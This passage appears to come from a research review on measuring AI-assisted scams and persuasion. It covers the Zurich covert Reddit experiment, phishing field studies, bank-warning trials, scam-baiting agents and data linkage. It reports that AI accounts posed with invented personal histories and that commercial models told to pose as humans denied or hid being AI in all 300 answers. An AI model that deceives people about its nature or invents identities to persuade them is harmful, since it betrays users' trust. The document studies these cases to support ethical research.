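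The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a research ethics commission elsewhere in Switzerland, thought breaking the rules was worse than ordinary deception because members' trust in each other was based on those rules. The moderators said they would have refused permission. Asking permission matters most when researchers suspect they will be refused, though that suspicion also gives them a reason not to ask.

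The researchers did intend to disclose the experiment, although some critics said otherwise. In the abstract, they promised to tell the community once the experiment had ended, and they approached the moderators in March. The problem was how and when they disclosed it. Someone who awarded a delta in November could not have learned the truth until the moderators published their post in late April, and someone who had stopped visiting the forum might never have seen it. The researchers could have prepared a private message to each poster and sent it on the day the experiment ended.

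The two sides also disagreed about whether the experiment had harmed anyone. The researchers thought it had done "little harm". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, thought the angry discussion on the forum was itself evidence of harm. Sara Gilbert, research director at a Cornell University laboratory that studies online communities, was more worried about the forum, since people may stop debating there if they suspect their opponents are bots. Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who received the comments, so neither side has measurements to support its view.

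An estimate of harm that counts only individual distress would miss the damage that worried Gilbert. The researchers described their 15 comments a day as negligible beside the forum's 7,000. That may be true of the reading experience, but when people learn that a few members are fake, they can start to doubt all the others. The usual rules for research on people are not designed to deal with this, since they address the risk to each participant.

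### OpenAI's test on the same forum's posts

The moderators argued that the experiment had been unnecessary because OpenAI had already studied AI persuasion using posts from the forum. OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the posts and, according to Alpert and Adams, recruited testers to evaluate them. In OpenAI's study, no forum member received an AI-written argument without knowing it.

This design avoids most of the objections because it involves no fake accounts, no profiling without consent and no intrusion into the forum. It is also cheaper and easier to repeat when a new model appears. Researchers can also show the same people both the human and AI replies to a post, which the Zurich team did not do.

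But it doesn't measure whether the person who wrote the post would change their mind. A tester who reads an argument about teachers' pay may never have had an opinion on the subject and so gives up nothing by calling the argument persuasive, while the poster would have to admit to changing a view they had stated in public. A tester also can't show whether the poster would have read a long reply, trusted a stranger's account of being a veteran, or answered with a question that the AI had to deal with. Testers also know what they are judging, as do the volunteers in many fraud studies.

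The moderators are therefore right that researchers could have learned much about AI persuasion without deceiving anyone, but wrong if they mean that OpenAI's test answers the same question. Sen and colleagues draw on the rules for infection trials, which require researchers to show first that no other method could give equivalent results. The Zurich researchers could perhaps have shown this for the effect of participants being unaware, but not for the comparison between generic and personalised arguments, which others had already tested in experiments with consenting participants.

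In a study of fraud, OpenAI's method would have the same limits as the rated scam messages described earlier.

### Which objections apply to a covert fraud study

Suppose a team wants an AI system to play Daniel in text messages to 1,000 people who have not agreed to take part. Nobody will lose money, because each conversation ends at a fake payment page.

The consent objection is stronger here than it was on Reddit, because the forum's members had at least asked strangers to argue with them, while Carol has not asked anyone to tell her that her savings are at risk. The team would still need a waiver of consent, on the conditions described earlier.

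A fraud study also cannot drop the false identity, because an AI system that introduces itself honestly is not imitating a scammer. The Zurich researchers, by contrast, could have tested AI arguments without any invented survivors. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines should explicitly prohibit identity impersonation in "deliberative spaces", places where people go to discuss ideas. A text message from a fake bank would fall outside that rule. Fraud researchers could limit the damage by inventing a bank instead of using a real one, and by forbidding the AI to claim an illness, a bereavement or an assault, though forbidding those claims would make the study less like romance fraud, where such stories are common.

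Profiling is easier to give up, at least in a first study. The Zurich experiment found no clear benefit from it. But that experiment tested debates about public questions, and a scammer may gain a great deal from knowing the name of Carol's bank. A team testing this would need a legal basis for collecting the information and a review that specifically covered the profiling. The university in Braunschweig had both when it allowed personalised phishing emails to its staff.

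It is less obvious whose rules the team would have to respect. Reddit has site-wide rules, and each forum has moderators who can refuse on behalf of its members. A workplace has an employer and sometimes a staff council. Nobody speaks for phone owners as a group. A messaging company could agree to the study, but its customers might feel it had no right to agree for them. Facebook's 2012 "emotional contagion" experiment shows that a platform's permission does not always prevent a backlash. The company altered the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether this changed what they posted. Although Facebook ran the experiment itself, there was an uproar when the results came out in 2014.

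A fraud study would have to debrief participants much faster than the Reddit experiment did. Reddit users could wait until April to learn that they had argued with a bot, but a person who believes that a criminal has access to her account may call her bank, cancel her cards or lie awake worrying. The team would have to explain the study to her individually within minutes of the last message, and be ready to help if she had already acted on the false warning.

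The unreviewed change of design also points to a difficulty for studies of conversational AI. On Reddit, a researcher could read a reply before an account posted it, and some offensive comments still got through. Daniel exchanges about forty messages with Carol and has to answer while she is still worried, which leaves little time for review. A study with 1,000 people would involve about 40,000 messages. Because neither the ethics committee nor the team could know in advance what the system would write, the committee would have to approve limits on what it may say and a way to stop a conversation immediately.

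### Whether covert experiments are ever acceptable

Some critics think researchers should never run experiments like this. Spitale opposes experiments on Reddit users without their knowledge, and Alpert and Adams call consent "the bare minimum". The moderators hold a similar view of interventions, although they are happy to share data and have worked with researchers who asked first. They argued that even a well-designed study would have been unethical if conducted this way, and that publishing the results would encourage others to try.

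There is a good case for a strict rule. Researchers tend to believe their own subject is important, so a rule with an exception for important subjects might not stop many of them. Covert experiments also reduce trust that the whole community shares, and each team has little reason to worry about how this affects the next one. Sen and colleagues compare the case with one from 2021, when researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system to see whether they would notice. In both cases the researchers relied on the good faith of people giving their time for free.

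A ban on all experiments without consent would also cover some that hardly anyone minds. For *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) began collecting data on Reddit in April 2025, the same month as the scandal. They had ethical approval and gave symbolic awards, worth about a dollar, to users who had not signed up for a study. Half the awards came from an account that looked human and half from one that identified itself as a bot. The team avoided forums about politics or mental health and screened out posts on sensitive subjects. The awards did not make people more active. It is hard to see whom this harmed, though the experiment also revealed much less about manipulation than the Zurich one.

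Others think covert experiments can be acceptable under strict conditions. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at the University of Oxford, told The Washington Post that research of high social value can justify deception, but stressed the importance of consent and of involving communities in the planning. Resnik and Finn similarly argued that live phishing experiments can be acceptable under strict conditions. The Coalition condemned the Zurich experiment but defended transparent experiments in the public interest. It warned that companies use such scandals to justify shutting out independent researchers, while running experiments on their own users with less oversight.

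In practice, this position would require an independent committee with the power to refuse, the agreement of the platform or community, and a prompt debriefing. The Zurich experiment's committee could only advise, nobody at Reddit had agreed to the study, and the disclosure came late and depended on the moderators. Because the researchers did not use these safeguards, the experiment's failure is not evidence against them. It does show that a team should not rely instead on good intentions and its own reading of each message.

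The conditional position seems more convincing for brief, harmless approaches, such as an award or a single false email. Its supporters sometimes overlook that a community with a real right to refuse will sometimes block the research. The moderators of r/changemyview would have refused, and the experiment would not have taken place there. None of the three safeguards would make it acceptable to frighten 1,000 people about their savings for two days, so the conditional rule would forbid a conversation like that, just as the strict rule does.

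### Opinions and losses

Even if the experiment had been ethical and its results sound, we could learn little from them about how many people lose money to AI-run fraud. People award a delta when they find an argument convincing, but Carol can send $8,400 without changing any of her opinions, as long as she believes Daniel. Giving a delta also costs no money, so an 18% rate of deltas can't be converted into a rate of payment.

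The experiment might have helped show whether people trust a stranger more when the stranger invents a painful past, as romance scammers often do. But the researchers did not randomly assign the invented identities, and the public archive doesn't show which of the 137 deltas resulted from them. To test the effect deliberately, another team would have to ask an ethics committee to approve the part of the Zurich experiment that people objected to most.

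## Gathering field evidence without staging a fraud

People targeted by scammers leave traces in server logs, bank ledgers and police files. Researchers can use these traces to study real losses without causing any. But the scammers choose whom to approach and what to say, and they seldom reveal whether they used AI.

### Redirecting real spam

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how many people act on criminal spam by redirecting some of its links to harmless websites. The spam came from Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Some of these computers relayed instructions from the criminals' servers to the machines that sent the emails. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became relays, and changed the links in the instructions passing through them. According to lecture slides on the paper, the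 experiment covered roughly 1.5% of Storm's output.

Some of the emails advertised an online pharmacy. On the researchers' copy of its site, visitors could fill a shopping basket, but clicking "Checkout" led to an error page before anyone could enter a name or card number. Other emails offered an electronic postcard to trick people into installing Storm. The researchers replaced that program with a harmless one that sent a single signal to their server and closed.

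| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Share of visits that led to this | 0.27% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

Per email sent, the first postcard campaign drew about 1.5 times as many visits as the pharmacy campaign but 47 times as many completed acts. A study that measured only visits would have missed nearly all of the difference in completed acts.

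The last step is still only a proxy for buying, since the researchers could not tell whether the 28 shoppers would have paid. The count of people who ran the program may be too low, because antivirus companies began to recognise the harmless version within days. Automated visitors were a problem here too, and the researchers had to filter them out. They made up about 10% of the internet addresses that reached the pharmacy site but sent 87% of the page requests.

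Kanich and colleagues defend the experiment by claiming that "we strictly reduce harm". The same people would have received the same emails anyway, because Storm's machines switch to another relay when one fails. The researchers' relays sent no spam themselves. They changed only where the links led, and the new sites neither infected anyone nor collected card numbers.

This is a better defence than a phishing simulation can offer, because a simulation adds a false message to somebody's inbox. The defence addresses harm but not consent, since nobody had agreed to be observed. The researchers could also have warned the people who fell for the spam, without changing the count, by replacing the error page with an explanation shown only after the final click.

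A messaging company could use the same idea on scam conversations by replacing any scammer's payment link it spotted with a warning page and counting how many people tried to open the link. Researchers would then see the outcome of real conversations, perhaps including some that AI had run, without writing any of the messages. This would not work where encryption prevents the company from reading messages, and the company couldn't tell from a link whether the sender had used AI.

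### Visitors to live phishing pages

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (*Sunrise to Sunset*, 2020) got closer to measuring actual losses by working with a major financial services company that criminals often imitate. Many phishing pages load a logo or other file from the real company's website, and some send victims there after taking their details. Either way, the company's server can record the visit and the address of the phishing page. If the visitor has used the real site before, the company may be able to link the visit to a customer account through an identifier in the browser.

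Between October 2018 and September 2019, the team recorded 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages, excluding automated traffic. At least 7.42% of visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. This figure combines the two steps after the click in the earlier formula for the chance of a loss, including the one that no experiment can measure. If 10% of recipients clicked, it would imply about 74 victims per 10,000 emails. But the people who click in one study may not resemble the visitors in another, and most criminal spam has a click rate far below 10%. Storm's pharmacy emails, for example, produced one visit for every 33,000 addresses.

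The true rate could well be higher than 7.42%. The company could not connect losses to visitors it had not identified, and it would not see a stolen password used at another company. The team also used its data to secure tens of thousands of accounts, which presumably prevented some losses. But a few visitors may have lost money for reasons unrelated to the phishing page, and there was no comparison group to show how many.

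The method also misses phishing pages that use nothing from the real site. It covered 39.1% of the known web hosts that imitated this company. The largest 10% of the attacks it covered accounted for 89% of the victims, so an average rate is a poor guide to a typical attack.

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) used Google's own logs to examine 100 phishing pages that criminals had built with Google Forms, a questionnaire tool, and that Google had since taken down. On average 13.7% of visitors submitted the form, but the rate ranged from 3% to 45% across pages. The researchers assumed that people who submitted a form had given a genuine password. They also warn that these pages may not be typical, and over 99% of the email addresses entered were university-style ".edu" addresses.

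The 13.7% figure measures how often people submitted a form, and the 7.42% figure measures how often they lost money. Dividing one by the other would not give a conversion rate, because the figures cover different pages, years and victims.

To see what happens after someone enters a login on a phishing page, Bursztein and colleagues entered 200 fake logins on such pages and waited for criminals to use them. Criminals tried 20% of the logins within 30 minutes. Using fake logins let the researchers measure this step without putting anyone at risk.

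The researchers also report about nine hijackings per million active Google users per day, counting only cases in which a person, not a program, took over the account. That is roughly 3,300 per million a year, or a third of 1%, if each case involves a different account. Few fraud studies have such a good denominator. The figure is still not a compliance rate, because some hijackers may have guessed passwords or stolen them with malware.

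Both studies predate ChatGPT. To repeat them for AI-written phishing, researchers would have to know which email led each visitor to the page and whether AI wrote it. Tracing the email is feasible, since Oest and colleagues matched phishing pages with reported emails. Establishing whether AI wrote it would require evidence from the criminals or their AI supplier. Even then, gangs that use AI may also build better pages or buy better lists of targets, so a higher loss rate would not show that AI had caused it.

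### Randomising the protection

Researchers can run an experiment on real fraud if they randomise the protection and only criminals carry out the attacks. Suppose Carol's bank develops a new warning in which it asks customers whether someone has told them to move money to keep it safe, and delays the payment for four hours if they say yes. The bank gives the new warning to a random half of its customers, while the rest keep the existing one. A year later, it compares the two groups' losses.

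If 0.20% of customers lose money with the old warning and 0.15% with the new one, the trial needs about 110,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would record about 220 victims in one group and 165 in the other. That is more victims than in any of the hypothetical experiments described earlier, but the researchers would not have caused any of the losses, and the new warning would have spared about 55 people.

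The bank could run a smaller trial by randomising only payments that its software already flags as suspicious. If 5% of those are scams under the old warning and 4% under the new one, about 6,700 payments per group would be enough to detect the difference.

An ethics board would still question the delay, which can hurt someone who is paying a genuine house deposit, so customers need a quick way to reach a person who can release the money. The bank also can't justify withholding the new warning for a year if there is already good evidence that it works. But banks often introduce changes in stages, and choosing the order at random is at least as fair as any other method. The bank could also announce that it is testing warnings, because Carol wouldn't learn anything about Daniel from that.

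Complaint records are an unreliable measure of losses, because a good warning may make victims more likely to report fraud. Suppose 100 customers with the old warning lose money and 60 report it. With the new warning, only 80 lose money, but 64 of them realise what has happened and report it. The bank's complaint records would make the new warning look worse. To avoid this, the bank could check payments in both groups against a list of known mule accounts. This check would still miss losses at other banks, and a scammer who hears about the warning may tell Carol to use a different account.

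No published trial appears to have randomised a bank's scam warnings and reported how much money customers then lost. The closest experiments, by Ho and colleagues and by Scheibe and colleagues, used staged attacks to test training and warnings.

Researchers would learn little about how persuasive the scams were, even from a successful trial. The 0.20% depends on how many customers the scammers approached, which the bank doesn't know. It also doesn't see the conversation before the payment, so it can't separate AI-run scams from the rest. If the warning became less effective each year, scammers might be getting better at preparing victims for it, with or without AI.

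### AI agents that pose as victims

Some researchers study scammers by building AI agents that pose as potential victims, keep the conversation going and record what the scammer does. *Victim as a Service* (2025) used 37 invented people with social media accounts, life stories and computer-generated selfies. In *Anansi*, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) studied job scams, in which a fake recruiter offers easy online work and then demands deposits before the victim can withdraw any earnings.

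| | *Victim as a Service* | Pitumpe and Rahmati |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July to August 2025 | April 2025 to January 2026 |
| Who made contact | Scammers wrote to the invented people | The system wrote to phone numbers, mostly ones the public had reported |
| Scammers found | 4,725 accounts | 7,028 phone numbers |
| Scammers engaged | 568 | 1,901 |

These transcripts contain details that victims often forget or delete. In *Victim as a Service*, conversations with at least ten turns lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest ran for 46 days and 487 messages. Scammers asked to move to another app in 63% of conversations. Those who mentioned a cryptocurrency address or payment account typically did so after 70 messages or more. A seven-day experiment, or one that stops at the first reply, would therefore miss many requests for money.

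The agents can't show how often people comply, because their designers decide what the agents agree to. But Pitumpe and Rahmati found evidence of real payments. Their system asked scammers where to send cryptocurrency and collected 354 different addresses. Public transaction records show that these addresses had received about $12.3 million, excluding transfers between them and apparent refunds. One address received about $2.1 million of this.

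Some of that money may have come from other scams or from people who were not victims. The total also leaves out payments to any addresses the system never obtained, and one scammer said each address was valid for only 30 minutes. Above all, the $12.3 million can't be turned into a compliance rate because nobody knows how many people the scammers contacted.

#### Consent from scammers

The scammers were human research subjects, so both teams needed their ethics boards to waive consent. Both boards judged the risk minimal. Pitumpe and Rahmati's board also accepted that the research would not be practicable if scammers knew about it, and the board for *Victim as a Service* separately approved the deception.

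The objections to deceiving members of an online forum apply less strongly to deceiving people who are trying to commit fraud, but an agent may reach an innocent person by mistake. *Victim as a Service* waited for strangers to write first, had a person approve at least the first ten exchanges, ended any conversation that did not look like a scam, and never wrote again to someone who had stopped replying. Pitumpe and Rahmati's system made the first contact, which is riskier because members of the public can report the wrong number. Of the numbers it tried, 692 were landlines, which suggests some may not have belonged to the people who sent the texts.

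The scammer may also be a victim. Many workers in scam compounds were trafficked there, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers threatened them with violence if they missed their quotas. An agent that chats for six weeks and never pays could make it harder for such a worker to meet a quota. Pitumpe and Rahmati argue that their agents add no new risk because they behave like ordinary targets. Real targets also waste scammers' time, but the agents do so by design, so a review board should at least ask how long each conversation needs to last.

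#### Signs of AI in the transcripts

The agents sometimes catch scammers using AI. One scammer sent a message that ended "please improve this sentence", apparently after pasting a prompt meant for a chatbot into the wrong window. *Victim as a Service* also reports four AI-generated voice clips of Elon Musk among 13 audio files. When Pitumpe and Rahmati ran 25 scammers' profile pictures through an AI detector, it flagged three, and the others came from real people's social media.

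Such slips prove that some scammers use AI, but they can't show how many do, because careful scammers leave no trace of it. Asking whether you are talking to an AI doesn't help either. Gressel and colleagues told three commercial models to pose as a person, then asked each model five versions of the question "Are you an AI?", 20 times per version. The models did not disclose that they were AIs in any of the 300 answers.

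### Interviews with scam workers

People who have worked in a scam operation know whether it uses AI, and they can consent to an interview as in any other study. Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held other roles, including team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts. For safety, they took detailed notes instead of recording the interviews.

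All 34 insiders interviewed about AI reported using ChatGPT, and they also described practices that a victim would never see. Thirty said workers reached ChatGPT through software that hides their location. At least three-quarters mentioned faked faces or voices, such as face-swapping in short video calls meant to prove that the scammer was real. Fewer than 35% described trials of automation, such as AI-written greetings.

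These percentages describe the people interviewed, not scams in general. Most of the sample had left compounds in Southeast Asia, so their evidence may already have been out of date when they spoke. Their evidence also comes from operations that employ many people. A gang that replaced its workers with software would leave few insiders to interview, so this method is likely to miss the most automated operations.

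Low-level workers also can't say much about losses, because they hand the victim over before the largest payments. Senior staff might know how many targets paid, but they have reasons to exaggerate or stay silent.

### Complaints and misuse reports

The AI-related complaints that the FBI counted in 2025 averaged about $40,000 in losses. They account for about 5% of the more than $17 billion that Americans reported losing to cyber fraud that year. Both numbers depend on victims recognising the fraud, reporting it and connecting it with AI. Oest and colleagues note that victims tend not to report cybercrime to the authorities.

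Labelling errors can matter even more than missing reports. Suppose AI-run scams catch 1,000 of 10,000 fraud victims, and 10% of each group complains, giving 100 complaints about AI scams and 900 about others. If 20% of the first group mention AI and 5% of the second wrongly blame it, the authorities will count 65 AI complaints, 45 of them mistaken. That count could rise the following year simply because more people had read about AI fraud.

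Victims often have no way of knowing that they are talking to an AI. In the week-long chat experiment by Gressel and colleagues, some participants suspected that one partner was an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the suspicion. One participant believed the AI when it claimed to be typing between work projects. Another accepted its apology for being forgetful after it forgot their name.

After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because participants reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away. Participants also had an easier choice than a real victim, since they knew that exactly one partner was artificial. A police officer who asks Carol whether Daniel was an AI may lead her to reinterpret his behavior in the same way, even though she hasn't been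 told whether he was one. People also mistake humans for AI, as participants in the voice study often did.

Even a correct "yes" covers very different cases. A person may have used AI to translate one sentence, to draft every reply or to run the whole conversation, and Carol's screen would look much the same.

AI developers can see how scammers use their products, which Carol can't. OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 reports are based on accounts it had linked to scams, so they give direct evidence of how scammers used ChatGPT. But a developer sees only the operations it detects on its own product, and it rarely learns what a target did next, as with the Cambodian operation described earlier.

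Detection may also be skewed towards obvious scams. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that companies offer for harmful text, using 250 invented conversations of each type. Meta's filter flagged 97.6% of tax scams but only 2% of romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting ones, but always for irrelevant reasons, such as classing a friendly joke as harassment. These results suggest that a slow, affectionate scam is less likely to come to the attention of developers' investigators than a threat about unpaid tax, though investigators have other evidence and may not miss the same share.

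### Linking platform logs to bank records

A messaging company knows whom a scammer contacted, an AI developer may know that the scammer used its model, and a bank knows who lost money. If these companies combined their records, researchers could estimate how many of the people contacted by AI-assisted scammers later lost money. Oest and colleagues have already linked visits to phishing pages with later fraud at one company. The design below extends that idea to conversations.

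| Party | What it supplies | What it learns about individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging company | The users contacted by accounts it later banned for scams, with dates and numbers of replies | Nothing about their payments |
| AI developer | Phone numbers, usernames and links from accounts it banned for scams | Nothing about the people targeted |
| Bank | Customers' scam losses in the 90 days after a first contact, and any money recovered | Nothing about their messages |
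| Independent linking body | A match between the records | Coded records without names |
| Researchers | A published analysis plan | Totals only |

The messaging company uses the developer's list to mark which banned accounts had a known connection to AI. The company and the bank then turn each customer's phone number into a code with a secret key that the linking body never receives. The key is necessary because there are few enough phone numbers that someone could otherwise code them all and look for matches. To allow for different contact dates, the bank sends the linking body dated losses for all participating customers. The linking body matches the codes, deletes them and gives the researchers totals, leaving out any group small enough to identify a person.

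The study needs approval from all three companies, their data protection officers, and an ethics board with the power to refuse. The bank should also ask customers for consent, which is much easier here than in an experiment. It can ask Carol in June for permission to use her records from January to May. She can learn everything about the study before deciding, because her answer can't change what she did in March. This removes the consent dilemma, although people who are ashamed of a loss may be more likely to refuse. The bank could check for this by comparing the total losses of consenting customers with those of all its customers.

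The companies must not let a scam continue in order to collect data. If the messaging company finds one in progress, it should block the account and warn the target at once. The study would then count some people as safe only because the company had interrupted the scam, so the researchers should report those cases separately.

Suppose the records cover 40,000 of the bank's customers. Scam accounts with a known link to AI contacted 10,000 of them, and 40 lost money (0.4%). Other scam accounts contacted 30,000, and 60 lost money (0.2%). Customers contacted by the AI-linked accounts lost money at twice the rate of the others, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 3 times.

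That ratio depends on how well the developer detects scams. Suppose undetected AI users contacted 10,000 of the 30,000 people in the comparison group, and 0.4% of those 10,000 also lost money. They would account for 40 of the group's 60 victims, leaving 20 among the other 20,000 people, or 0.1%. The true ratio would then be four. A developer that mainly detects clumsy operations could distort the result in the other direction.

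Some losses would also go unseen. Carol may pay from another bank, or never notice that she has been defrauded. If Daniel persuades her to move to another app, the first company's log will end there. About a third of the conversations in *Victim as a Service* moved to WhatsApp.

The ratio also would not show how much AI contributed, because gangs that use it may also be better organised or choose richer targets. The dates of the developer's account bans could help. If a gang's success rate falls just after it loses access, while other gangs' rates stay the same, AI was probably helping. The developer could not randomly delay bans to improve the comparison, since that would leave known scammers at work. A gang that quickly switched to another company's model might also show no fall, even if it depended heavily on AI.
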